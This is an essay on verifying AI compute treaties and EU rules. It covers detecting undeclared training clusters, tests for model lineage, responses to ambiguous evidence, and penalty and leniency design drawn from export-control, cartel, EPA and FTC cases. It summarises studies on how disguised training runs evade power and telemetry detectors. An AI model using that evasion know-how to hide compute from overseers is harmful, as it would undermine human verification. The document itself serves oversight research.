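| Chip count and sales records | Yes | The size of the cluster and its earliest start date |
| Electricity records | Yes, if the utility kept them | The days of heavy use |
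| Job and network logs | Yes, but the owner may have changed them | What the owner says the chips did |
| Partial re-running | Yes, if the owner kept checkpoints, data and code | Whether the declared work produces the declared results |
| Fast power meters and probes | Only for work done after installation | Whether the chips are training a model |
| Protected readings from the chips | Only for work done after installation | Whether the chips are training a model |
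| Network taps with hashes | Only for work done after installation | Whether the owner's stored records are genuine |

A country that fits taps and meters at its declared sites still benefits from them when an undeclared site is found. If part of a run used a declared cluster, that cluster's records are trustworthy and may identify the rest of the run.

The technology is also immature. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

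### Recognising training as it happens

If a discovered cluster is still running, inspectors can attach instruments to see whether it is training a model. Three teams published tests of this in 2026, using different instruments, and each measured how well its method worked against someone trying to disguise the training.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for signs of training in the power supply of a whole facility. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The program follows that rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the program identified at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a large run.

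With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute period, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. The team therefore combined the periods into a single verdict on each run, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% however long the monitoring lasts. Against the most effective of eight forms of concealment, the program still caught 87% of runs within a day. In a small test, runs concealed this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. If the same held for large models, an owner who concealed a run this way on the 1,000-chip cluster for 180 days would get the equivalent of only about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP of unconcealed compute.

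All the power readings were simulated, and nobody has tried the method on a real data centre. Lawful work with a regular rhythm, such as running a model on a large batch of documents, can also trigger a detection. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to about a third, so ordinary electricity records are useless for this test.

The second study, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), used real hardware but only one chip, an Nvidia H200. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the chip's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished between training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. They then recorded training disguised in four ways,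 and tested the program on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for a characteristic dip in power raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a program that detects training from the readings of power, temperature and memory use that Nvidia chips already produce once a second. Their 1,404 runs covered nine chip models, from a laptop's to the data-centre B200, and used up to eight chips at a time. The program identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. When they used full knowledge of the program to disguise training, it detected 43% to 87% of the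 disguises it hadn't seen before. It did much better when the disguised training ran on several chips, detecting at least 98%, because the traffic between the chips also reveals training.

| Study | Evidence | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole facility | At least 96% of training caught in five minutes | 87% of runs caught in a day, against the best concealment tested |
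| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the cables of one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught for the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% caught for the hardest disguises |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for an owner who has already hidden a cluster, and even its figures may be optimistic. The researchers invented the disguises themselves in a matter of months, and a government could spend years on better ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results also assume that the owner can't falsify the readings, which would require secure hardware that today's chips lack. An external probe avoids that weakness, but someone has to guard it.

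None of these methods identifies the model or measures how much training it has had. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they study, partly because models increasingly train on text that other models generate. A cluster that spent six months generating such text would appear to be doing inference, although the European Commission counts that work as part of training.

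### Whether one model descends from another

A discovered model may be an altered copy of a known one. If so, most of its training probably took place elsewhere, and the cluster where inspectors found it may have been used for very little of it. Otherwise, somebody trained the model from scratch, and the inspectors need to find out where.

Training starts from random weights, and traces of them remain in the trained model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses these traces to test whether two models started from different random weights. The method generates alternative versions of one model that would have been equally likely if the two were unrelated. In a simple case, it shuffles the order of units within a layer, which doesn't change what the model does. If the original pair is more alike than the pairs that include a shuffled version, the models are probably related.

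The result is a p-value, the probability of finding at least this much similarity between unrelated models. If the real pair is more alike than all 99 shuffled pairs, the p-value is 1 in 100. This would be convincing evidence if inspectors were testing only one suspected parent. If they compared the discovered model with 1,000 known ones, they would expect about ten matches that strong by chance, so they would need a much stricter cut-off and thousands of shuffled pairs to reach it.

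The test still works after one of the models has had extensive further training. A second version compares the models' internal activity and works despite changes to the design or deliberate alterations to the weights. It identified which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B were used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, and it worked even when individual layers had been retrained from scratch. This version doesn't give an exact p-value, but in experiments its scores behaved like p-values.

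Inspectors would also need dated files to tell which of two matching models came first. If the models don't match, inspectors can conclude only that they had different starting weights. The test therefore counts a model trained from scratch on another's answers as independent, even if it learned nearly everything from those answers.

An owner may refuse to hand over a model's weights but let inspectors ask it questions. Inspectors can then put the same questions to the suspected parent model and several unrelated models, and check whether the discovered model's answers match the parent's unusually often, especially on odd mistakes. This is weaker evidence than comparing weights, because separate developers train on much of the same public text and their models give similar answers as a result. It would be better to compare the weights in a secure room and release only the result.

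### How much training a model has had

Inspectors can count a model's parameters from its weights, but they have to estimate how much data it was trained on. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that means 2 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Many developers use far more data, because it makes a small model more capable and small models are cheaper to run. At 150 tokens per parameter, training the same model would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

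The hardware calculation can narrow this range. In 180 days at 40% utilisation, the 1,000 H100s could have trained a 100-billion-parameter model on at most about 10 trillion tokens. To stay below 10^24 FLOP, the owner would have had to stop at about 1.7 trillion tokens, slightly under the rule of thumb. A capable 100-billion-parameter model trained from scratch would therefore be a reason to suspect a banned run, even before anyone had seen the training logs. It wouldn't be proof, because a developer under a strict limit might deliberately train a large model on too little data.

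Inspectors can also estimate the model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose training compute they know. The estimate is rough because training methods keep improving, so a score that once took 10^25 FLOP may later take a fraction of that. A model trained on a stronger model's answers will also score higher than its own compute would suggest. This uncertainty matters less for the European Commission, which can designate a model based on its capabilities, than for a treaty that bans training above a fixed amount of compute.

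### Acting on ambiguous findings

Many investigations will end with an ambiguous finding like the 375,000 unexplained chip-hours, which could have come from either slow code or a hidden extension of the run. Baker and colleagues set out five responses, from least to most severe.

Inspectors can first ask the owner to explain. Arms control studies have found standing commissions of experts useful for this, because the two sides can settle technical questions before they become accusations. If the explanation is poor, the inspectors can concentrate on the doubtful site, with more interviews, re-running and analysts than they could manage at every site. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear plant measure its whole stock again. The third step is more intrusive access, such as letting inspectors read code that they would normally test only through a sealed system.

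In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its clusters while they investigate. The last option is a partial penalty, or a penalty applied with some probability, to deter owners from splitting a large violation into small, ambiguous ones. This would penalize some honest owners and be hard to reconcile with a law like the EU's, which allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches.

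Baker and colleagues don't say how sure inspectors should be before taking each step, but the consequences of a mistake suggest an answer. Rented at $2 an hour per chip, 1,000 H100s earn $48,000 a day, so a needless 30-day pause would cost their owner about $1.4 million. If inspectors wrongly leave the cluster running, it can complete a banned run in 29 days. At a site with 100,000 chips, a pause would cost $4.8 million a day, but a banned run would take only seven hours. Under a strict ban, it therefore makes little sense to wait for strong evidence before ordering a pause, at least if the pause is short and the authority could compensate an honest owner. Under the EU's threshold, which only adds duties, inspectors can ask questions first.

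Deleting a model or naming a state as a cheat is much harder to undo, so it justifies a higher standard. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that an agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every technical fault as deliberate, but that cheaters will feel safe if they can blame any anomaly on a malfunction. It proposes testing the equipment for typical faults beforehand and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that must end in a finding of either error or malice.

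In some cases, inspectors won't be able to establish what the chips were used for because the logs are gone or the staff have left. An owner who destroyed the records after the discovery is in a different position from one who never kept them, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate itself a violation. Inspectors could then act on the refusal, which they can prove, without proving what the chips computed.

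## Duties and penalties after a discovery: evidence from enforcement

When somebody finds an undeclared cluster or model, the owner has to take several steps in the right order, and the authority has to decide how to penalize the omission. There are almost no AI law cases to learn from, so the best evidence comes from American export controls, cartel cases, pollution rules and orders to delete models that companies built from data they had no right to use.

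### What to do first

The owner should report the discovery before investigating it, even if it knows little more than where the chips are and whether they are running. Companies often prefer to investigate first so that they can give a complete account. Waiting is risky if the cluster is running, because 2,000 H100s would need only about 12 days to complete a training run that Scher and colleagues would ban. A short notice within 24 hours, followed by a full account, warns the authority without forcing the owner to guess at the details.

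The owner must then preserve the evidence before anyone turns off the machines, because cutting the power erases the chips' working memory. Many systems also delete old logs automatically after a few weeks, so a preservation order should make the owner switch off automatic deletion and keep the checkpoints, code, training data, job logs, purchase records and staff messages. The owner should also hash every weights file so that inspectors can later tell whether anyone has altered it. Other companies need their own orders, because a cloud provider may have the usage records and a utility may have the hourly power readings.

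The duty to preserve records also needs a penalty. Under US law, a person who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation hasn't begun. An AI treaty would have to require each member to pass a similar law, because the treaty would bind states and not the engineers who can delete the files.

The next step is to suspend the training run or model. Engineers can suspend a training run by saving a last checkpoint and stopping the job. For a finished model, the developer can stop all copying and limit access to a few named people. Whether the model must also stop serving customers depends on which rule the developer broke. A model above the EU's threshold is lawful once its developer meets the extra duties, so an immediate shutdown could hurt customers more than a few more weeks of use would. The service should stop if the rule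 bans the model.

Inspectors should only then start the slower work of finding out what the chips computed or how the developer made the model. Their findings should lead to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | For a cluster | For a model | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late declaration | Owner registers the chips and keeps using them | Developer notifies the authority and takes on the usual duties | Somebody honestly omitted a lawful item |
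| Restriction | Inspectors monitor the work or limit the size of runs | Developer withdraws the model from sale or limits who can use it | The item is lawful but risky, or its owner has lost the authority's trust |
| Custody | Inspectors seal the chips | Authority and developer each hold half the key to an encrypted copy | The facts are in dispute, or a court needs the evidence |
| Destruction | Inspectors watch a contractor crush the chips | Developer deletes every known copy | The rules prohibit the item and nobody has a good reason to keep it |

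### Why destruction comes last

Inspectors can reverse the first three outcomes if those were mistaken, but they can't restore deleted weights. A mistake is quite likely with models, because a model's file doesn't record how much compute went into training it. If an authority wrongly ordered the deletion of the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model, the developer would need 140 days on 2,000 H100s to retrain it, at a cost of about $13 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour.

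Deletion also destroys evidence of any more serious violation. In the previous section's example, inspectors couldn't tell whether 375,000 unexplained chip-hours came from slow code or from a hidden extension of the run, but they might have been able to tell from the checkpoints. A rule requiring immediate deletion would therefore suit the developer with the most to hide. It would also leave an innocent developer unable to prove what it had destroyed, as Iraq was.

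One argument for deleting the weights sooner is that someone could steal them while the investigation continues. Custody removes most of that risk if the authority keeps the only remaining copy encrypted and offline. Neither custody nor deletion deals with copies that the developer failed to mention.

Deletion alone may not achieve much, because a developer that keeps its chips, code and data can use the same 140 days to rebuild the model. An authority that orders deletion therefore also has to restrict the cluster.

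### What a developer should pay for reporting itself

All of these duties start sooner if the owner comes forward, so the penalty has to make reporting cheaper than silence. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much cheaper. A violator that reports itself pays a certain amount, r. One that stays silent pays a larger fine, s, but only if the authority catches it, which happens with probability p. The violator will report only if:

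r ≤ p × s

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of up to €300 million for an undeclared model. If it sees a 20% chance of detection, it would expect to pay an average of 0.2 × €300 million, or €60 million, by staying silent. If the Commission fined it more than that for reporting itself, staying silent would be the better choice financially. The discount for reporting therefore has to be at least €240 million, or 80%.

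The formula also gives a reason not to forgive the omission completely. If reporting an omission carried no penalty, a developer could leave out a model, profit from it for a year and then declare it. Charging the full €60 million leaves the average cost of an omission unchanged, so developers have as much reason as before to get their declarations right.

The authority also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate developers who confess. Suppose it examines one in five of 1,000 developers at €1 million each, for a total of €200 million. If the 50 developers with something to report come forward, it can examine one in five of the remaining 950 for €190 million, and anyone who stays silent still faces the same chance of being examined. Companies that dislike uncertainty also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a €300 million bill.

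The formula becomes much harder to satisfy when detection is unlikely.

| Chance of detection | Most a self-reporter can pay if the fine for silence is €300 million | Fine for silence needed to charge a self-reporter €60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €150 million | €120 million |
| 20% | €60 million | €300 million |
| 5% | €15 million | €1.2 billion |
| 1% | €3 million | €6 billion |

With a 1% chance of detection, the authority must either fine the company only €3 million or threaten a fine equal to 60% of its annual turnover. The EU's 3% limit rules out the larger fine. A large cluster probably belongs near the top of the table, because satellites and sales records can reveal it. An unreleased model may belong near the bottom, so leniency matters more for models than for clusters.

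Inspectors' mistakes lower the limit further. If inspectors detect only half of the omissions in the declarations they examine, the 20% chance of an examination becomes a 10% chance of a fine, and the most a self-reporter can pay falls to €30 million. This is a realistic problem for AI because many tests of past computation give ambiguous results.

The discount should also shrink as evidence accumulates. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, a suspect who confesses before the police have much evidence should get a larger reduction than one who waits. If the authority has already asked for a site's electricity bills and the company now thinks it has an 80% chance of being caught, it will report even if the reduced penalty is €240 million.

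Some violators will stay silent whatever the discount. A company may underestimate the risk, know that its omission is unusually well hidden, or not realise that it has broken a rule. The last problem is serious for declarations, because a developer can't report a cluster it has forgotten. The discount may even discourage it from looking if it expects to pay €60 million for whatever it finds. The authority therefore also needs to require regular internal audits.

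### Whether leniency works in practice

The most rigorous evidence comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation started. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested the effect of this policy using every indictment and similar charging document from a 20-year period.

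Undetected cartels don't appear in such records, so Miller first used a model to predict how an effective leniency policy would change the number of cartels discovered. If leniency helps authorities catch cartels, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find. The tests were consistent with both effects. An AI authority that introduced leniency should therefore expect a burst of late declarations at first and shouldn't take it as a sign that compliance is getting worse.

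Brenner (2009) found no evidence that a European programme from 1996 made collusion harder. Its data end in 2003, so they include little from after 2002, when the Commission made immunity more certain for the first company to come forward. The contrast between the two studies suggests that companies need to know in advance what penalty they will face if they confess, although the studies also used different cases and methods.

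Every cartel member has to worry that another will confess first, but a developer that hides a cluster of its own chips and tells no other company does not. If several companies were involved, each would have that worry. An authority could then offer the best terms to whichever of the chip owner, the developer and the customer reported first.

Pollution control is a closer match because a single company can report itself. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived or reduced fines for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that, on average, facilities that had committed to this kind of self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, and regulators inspected them less closely.

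Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records, but none among those with a history of problems. A regulator that relaxed its checks on every company that reported itself would be trusting some that hadn't changed.

The policy also seems to attract mainly minor disclosures. *Big field, small potatoes* compared violations that companies disclosed under it with those that the EPA found by its usual methods. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned missing paperwork than pollution. In AI, the equivalent would be companies filing late forms about known clusters without disclosing unknown ones. The result doesn't prove that leniency fails for serious violations, because a company might still expect to lose too much by admitting one.

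The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, received nearly 30% more disclosures of significant violations in the year after it announced new incentives than in the year before. Useful tips from industry rose by nearly 20%. This evidence is more recent than Miller's but weaker, because the bureau compared two years without a control group. The United States was also adding many export restrictions in those years, so there were more rules that companies could violate.

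### How US export controls reward disclosure

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) made those incentives part of the regulations. A company that finds a significant violation should notify the bureau as soon as possible and deliver a full account within 180 days. The bureau recommends that the company review its exports from the previous five years, since the company gets no credit for anything it leaves out. The company must keep all relevant documents until the case is over.

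Minor violations follow a faster route. A company can send a short description of each, combine a quarter's violations into one submission, and normally expect a warning letter or no action within 60 days. The same approach would suit declarations of AI compute, because inspectors could deal quickly with wrong serial numbers and late forms and spend more of their time on missing clusters.

A company that discloses an illegal export still needs the department's permission to use or sell the goods. It can ask for permission when it makes the disclosure, and since 2024 anyone else who holds the goods can ask too. To return the goods to the United States, a company only has to notify the bureau.

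In an ordinary case, a company that reports its own violation faces a base penalty of at most half the value of the transaction, instead of up to the full value. The bureau then adjusts the amount for factors such as cooperation, harm and whether it would probably have granted a licence. For an illegal sale of 2,000 H100s for $60 million, the base penalty would be up to $30 million with disclosure and up to $60 million without.

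Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, a 50% penalty discount for self-reporting gives a company reason to report only if it thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being caught. Epoch AI assumed a detection rate of about 25% for chip smuggling. At that rate, the seller would pay an average of $15 million if it stayed silent, half of what it would pay if it reported.

The 2024 rule narrows this gap by treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. If silence raised the fine to the legal maximum of $120 million, a 25% chance of detection would make the average cost of silence $30 million, the same as for disclosure. But the bureau can choose whether to increase the fine. The rule also removed the fixed percentage reductions for some mitigating factors, so it is now harder for a company to predict what it will pay if it confesses.

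Bosch, a German engineering company, exported about $72.4 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei between 2020 and 2024, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). Bosch reported the exports before finishing its own investigation. In 2026, the Justice Department declined to prosecute, and the Bureau of Industry and Security fined Bosch about $36 million, half the value of the exports, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

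The German engineering firm Exyte also disclosed its violations, which involved $2.85 million of parts for a chip factory in Beijing. It paid $1.5 million, or 53% of the parts' value. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, paid about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of its shipments, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). A company that expected Bosch's treatment if it confessed and Applied Materials' if it was caught should report if it thinks the chance of being caught is at least 25%. But disclosure isn't the only difference between the cases, because Applied Materials also shipped far more sensitive goods than Exyte did.

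The bureau's threats have also become more credible. Civil and criminal penalties for export violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Larger fines for staying silent let the bureau fine self-reporters more while still giving them a reason to report. But a few very large cases can account for most of such a rise, so it is weak evidence of a change in the chance of detection.

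### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has already ordered companies to destroy models they built from data they had collected or kept improperly.

| Company | What it had done | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Used deception to collect Facebook users' data for political profiling | The data, and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
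| Everalbum (2021) | Kept photos after users closed their accounts, and trained face recognition on users' photos | The photos of former users, face data taken without consent, and the face recognition models |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent | The children's data, and any algorithms derived from it |
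| Rite Aid (2023) | Used face recognition that wrongly identified shoppers as thieves | The images, and any models or algorithms developed from them |

These orders cover derived products as well as the original data. This is a useful precedent, because a developer told to delete only an undeclared model might keep a smaller one trained on that model's answers. The Rite Aid order also required the company to tell outside firms to delete what they had received. It banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, so the company had no immediate reason to rebuild the system.

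The FTC relies heavily on the company's word to check compliance with a deletion order. Everalbum and WW had to confirm the deletion in written statements under penalty of perjury. A false statement would be a crime, and breaking an FTC order can bring heavy fines, but neither threat helps unless someone discovers a surviving copy. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt when the FTC issued its order, so fines would hardly have deterred it.

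The Cambridge Analytica case shows that written assurances of deletion can be unreliable. Facebook demanded that the company delete the data after a newspaper report in December 2015, and later received certificates that it had done so. In March 2018, journalists reported that copies still existed.

Deletion may also come too late to take away much of the advantage. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had already released a new face recognition model trained without its users' photos. Under the order, the company had to delete the older models but could keep its staff, its customers and what it had learned.

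### Why nobody can prove that weights are gone

An inspector who watches an engineer delete a weights file can't confirm that it was the last copy. The 200-gigabyte model from the earlier examples takes less than three minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and a copy on a drive in somebody's desk leaves no trace on the network.

Even a small chance that each employee kept a copy of the weights adds up. If 40 employees had access and each had a 0.5% chance of having kept a copy, the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. Access logs can narrow the list of people to question, but only if they go back to the beginning of training.

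Derived models are even harder to identify, because comparing weights won't reveal that a model was trained from scratch on the original's answers. The developer could also have included those answers in the training data for its next large model. Whether that model must also be deleted depends on how much it derives from the original, and an order covering anything derived "in part" from the original might apply to most of a company's later work.

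Inspectors can verify the destruction of chips much more easily, by checking each chip's serial number against sales records and then watching a machine crush it. The owner can't use a crushed chip again but may be able to buy another.

An order to delete weights is therefore better understood as a ban on keeping or using them, with deletion as the first step. The developer should list all known copies, delete them in front of an inspector and accept that any copy found later will count as deliberate concealment. Former employees should also hear about the order, since they may be the only people who know of another copy.

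### Penalise every omission or forgive prompt correction?

One argument for penalising every omission is that a miscount and a secret plan can produce the same training logs, so if the rules excused honest mistakes, cheaters could claim to have made one. Most US export controls avoid this problem by making companies liable whatever they knew, though intent can increase the fine. Penalising every mistake also gives developers a reason to hire enough people to count their chips.

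Critics reply that this mostly punishes companies that look for their own mistakes. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* (2026) points out that Exyte paid $1.5 million even though it investigated and disclosed violations that outside distributors had carried out. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if the government becomes more aggressive towards companies that report themselves, more of them may choose to resolve such problems internally. Law firms advise the companies that pay these fines, so they have an interest in leniency, but the warning follows directly from Kaplow and Shavell's formula.

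Supporters of forgiveness mainly want the declaration to be complete. Having a forgotten cluster on the register is more useful to inspectors than a fine, and an owner that expects a fine may never register the cluster. Weapons treaties have mostly taken this approach, and Albania's quick report of its forgotten chemical agent is the kind of behaviour supporters hope for.

The objection to forgiveness is that a cheater can use a hidden cluster until inspectors come close, then claim to have just found it. The Justice Department faced this problem with Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment whose staff in Russia had sold to a weapons manufacturer. The company learned of some allegations from a whistleblower in April 2022 and investigated, but did not tell the department until that October, days before a journalist published the story.

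The Justice Department gave Extreme Networks partial credit for its disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) explains that the disclosure came too late for a full pardon, but the company avoided prosecution by paying about $976,000 and accepting three years of reporting duties. Under the department's policy of March 2026, companies in this position normally get a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the usual range. Including a separate Treasury penalty, Extreme Networks paid a total of about $2.5 million, at least five times its revenue from the sales.

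A middle category like this reduces the reward for waiting but doesn't remove it. A cheater might still stay silent and report only if a journalist calls, accepting the smaller discount. The authority can limit this by publishing reporting deadlines, for example by offering the best terms only to owners that report before it announces an inspection of the site.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the chance of detection. If inspectors will probably find a large cluster, its owner will report it even under fairly strict rules, and the fine gives the owner a reason to count carefully. If inspectors have little chance of finding an unreleased model, a heavy fine for admitting to it will mostly discourage its owner from reporting it. This is a good reason to treat undeclared clusters more strictly than undeclared models, even though the models may be more dangerous.

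Both sides could also accept recording every late discovery as a breach while imposing little or no penalty for some of them. The record would let the authority spot a company that makes the same honest mistake every year.

### Repeat omissions

The significance of a second omission depends on whether it has the same cause as the first. The Bureau of Industry and Security is more lenient when a single accidental error, such as putting a product in the wrong category, causes many violations. A company is more likely to lose its right to export after several unrelated violations, because they suggest that it has no working system for following the rules. If one faulty spreadsheet left five clusters off a declaration, an AI authority should treat the omissions as one mistake. If the company corrected the spreadsheet and then omitted a sixth cluster, it would have to explain that omission separately.

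The EPA doesn't offer its most generous terms to a facility that has had the same or a closely related violation in the past three years. Toffel and Short's results support a rule of this kind, since they found no improvement at facilities with poor records. Under the American export rules, the bureau normally considered only the previous five years of a company's history until 2024, when it removed that limit.

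Taking away the whole discount after one omission would be a mistake, because the company would then have no financial reason to report the next. The formula already allows a higher charge for a second omission, because inspectors will watch the company more closely after the first. If its chance of being caught rose from 20% to 50%, the most it would pay for a second confession would rise from €60 million to €150 million, and reporting would still be no worse for the company than staying silent.

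### Whistleblowers

An employee who might report an undeclared model raises the chance of detection without any new sensors or inspectors. If the company thinks one such employee raises that chance from 5% to 20%, the expected penalty for concealing the model quadruples.

Authorities can encourage employees to report violations by offering protection or money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties in cases that bring in more than $1 million. Ten percent of a €300 million fine would be €30 million, enough to make up for a lost career. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* reviews proposals to pay the first cartel member or manager who brings hard evidence of an undetected cartel, and describes the empirical evidence on leniency programmes as scarce. But an employee who expects a large share of the fine may wait for the violation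 to grow before reporting it.

Companies worry that whistleblower rewards will lead staff to go straight to the government. To address this, the Justice Department's policy gives companies 120 days to disclose after an internal report. *One Policy For All* (JD Supra, 2026) describes this window as a reason to respond quickly. The idea is sound, but 120 days is long enough for a running cluster of 2,000 H100s to train a model up to the EU's threshold.

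The interests of a company and its employees can also conflict. The agreements with Bosch and Extreme Networks don't protect individuals from prosecution. Under similar terms, an engineer who had hidden a cluster would have good reason to keep it from the company's lawyers. Angelucci and Han note that many corporate reporting schemes shield the employees involved, while schemes that encourage employees to report are rare and have no consistent way of dealing with the company. An AI authority would have to decide in advance whether a company's report protects its employees, and how to treat the company when an employee reports. Protecting junior staff who bring records and cooperate seems worthwhile, because they often know where the model copies are.

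### Benefits already gained

A developer may have earned money from an undeclared model for years before anyone finds it. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that under the Justice Department's policy, even a company that avoids prosecution has to give up its gains and compensate any victims. Half of what Extreme Networks paid the department was forfeiture of this kind. Without forfeiture, a developer could profit by breaking the rules and confessing later.

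But taking back the gains makes reporting less attractive, because a company that stays silent usually keeps them. If the gain is B, the company that reports pays B + r, and the company that stays silent pays an average of p × (B + s). The most that the authority can charge on top of the gain is therefore:

r ≤ p × s − (1 − p) × B

If the undeclared model earned €40 million, and the chance of detection and the fine are still 20% and €300 million, the limit falls from €60 million to €28 million. If the model earned €80 million, the limit is minus €4 million, so the company would stay silent even if the authority charged no fine for disclosure. Silence would cost it an average of €76 million, less than the €80 million it gained. Leniency can't change that, so the authority would need a larger fine or a better chance of detection.

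A developer's gain from a breach depends on whether it could have trained the model lawfully. A model above the EU's threshold would have been lawful if the developer had notified the Commission and met its duties, so the gain is mainly the money it saved by skipping tests and security, plus any profit from releasing the model earlier. If the model was trained in breach of a ban, the gain is all the profit from it. American export rules similarly reduce a fine when the government would probably have granted the licence.

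Some gains can't be measured in money. The developer may have used the model to write software, generate data for its successor or learn which training methods work. An authority can restrict a successor trained on that data and delay the developer's next large run to offset some of the time it gained, but it can't remove what the researchers learned.
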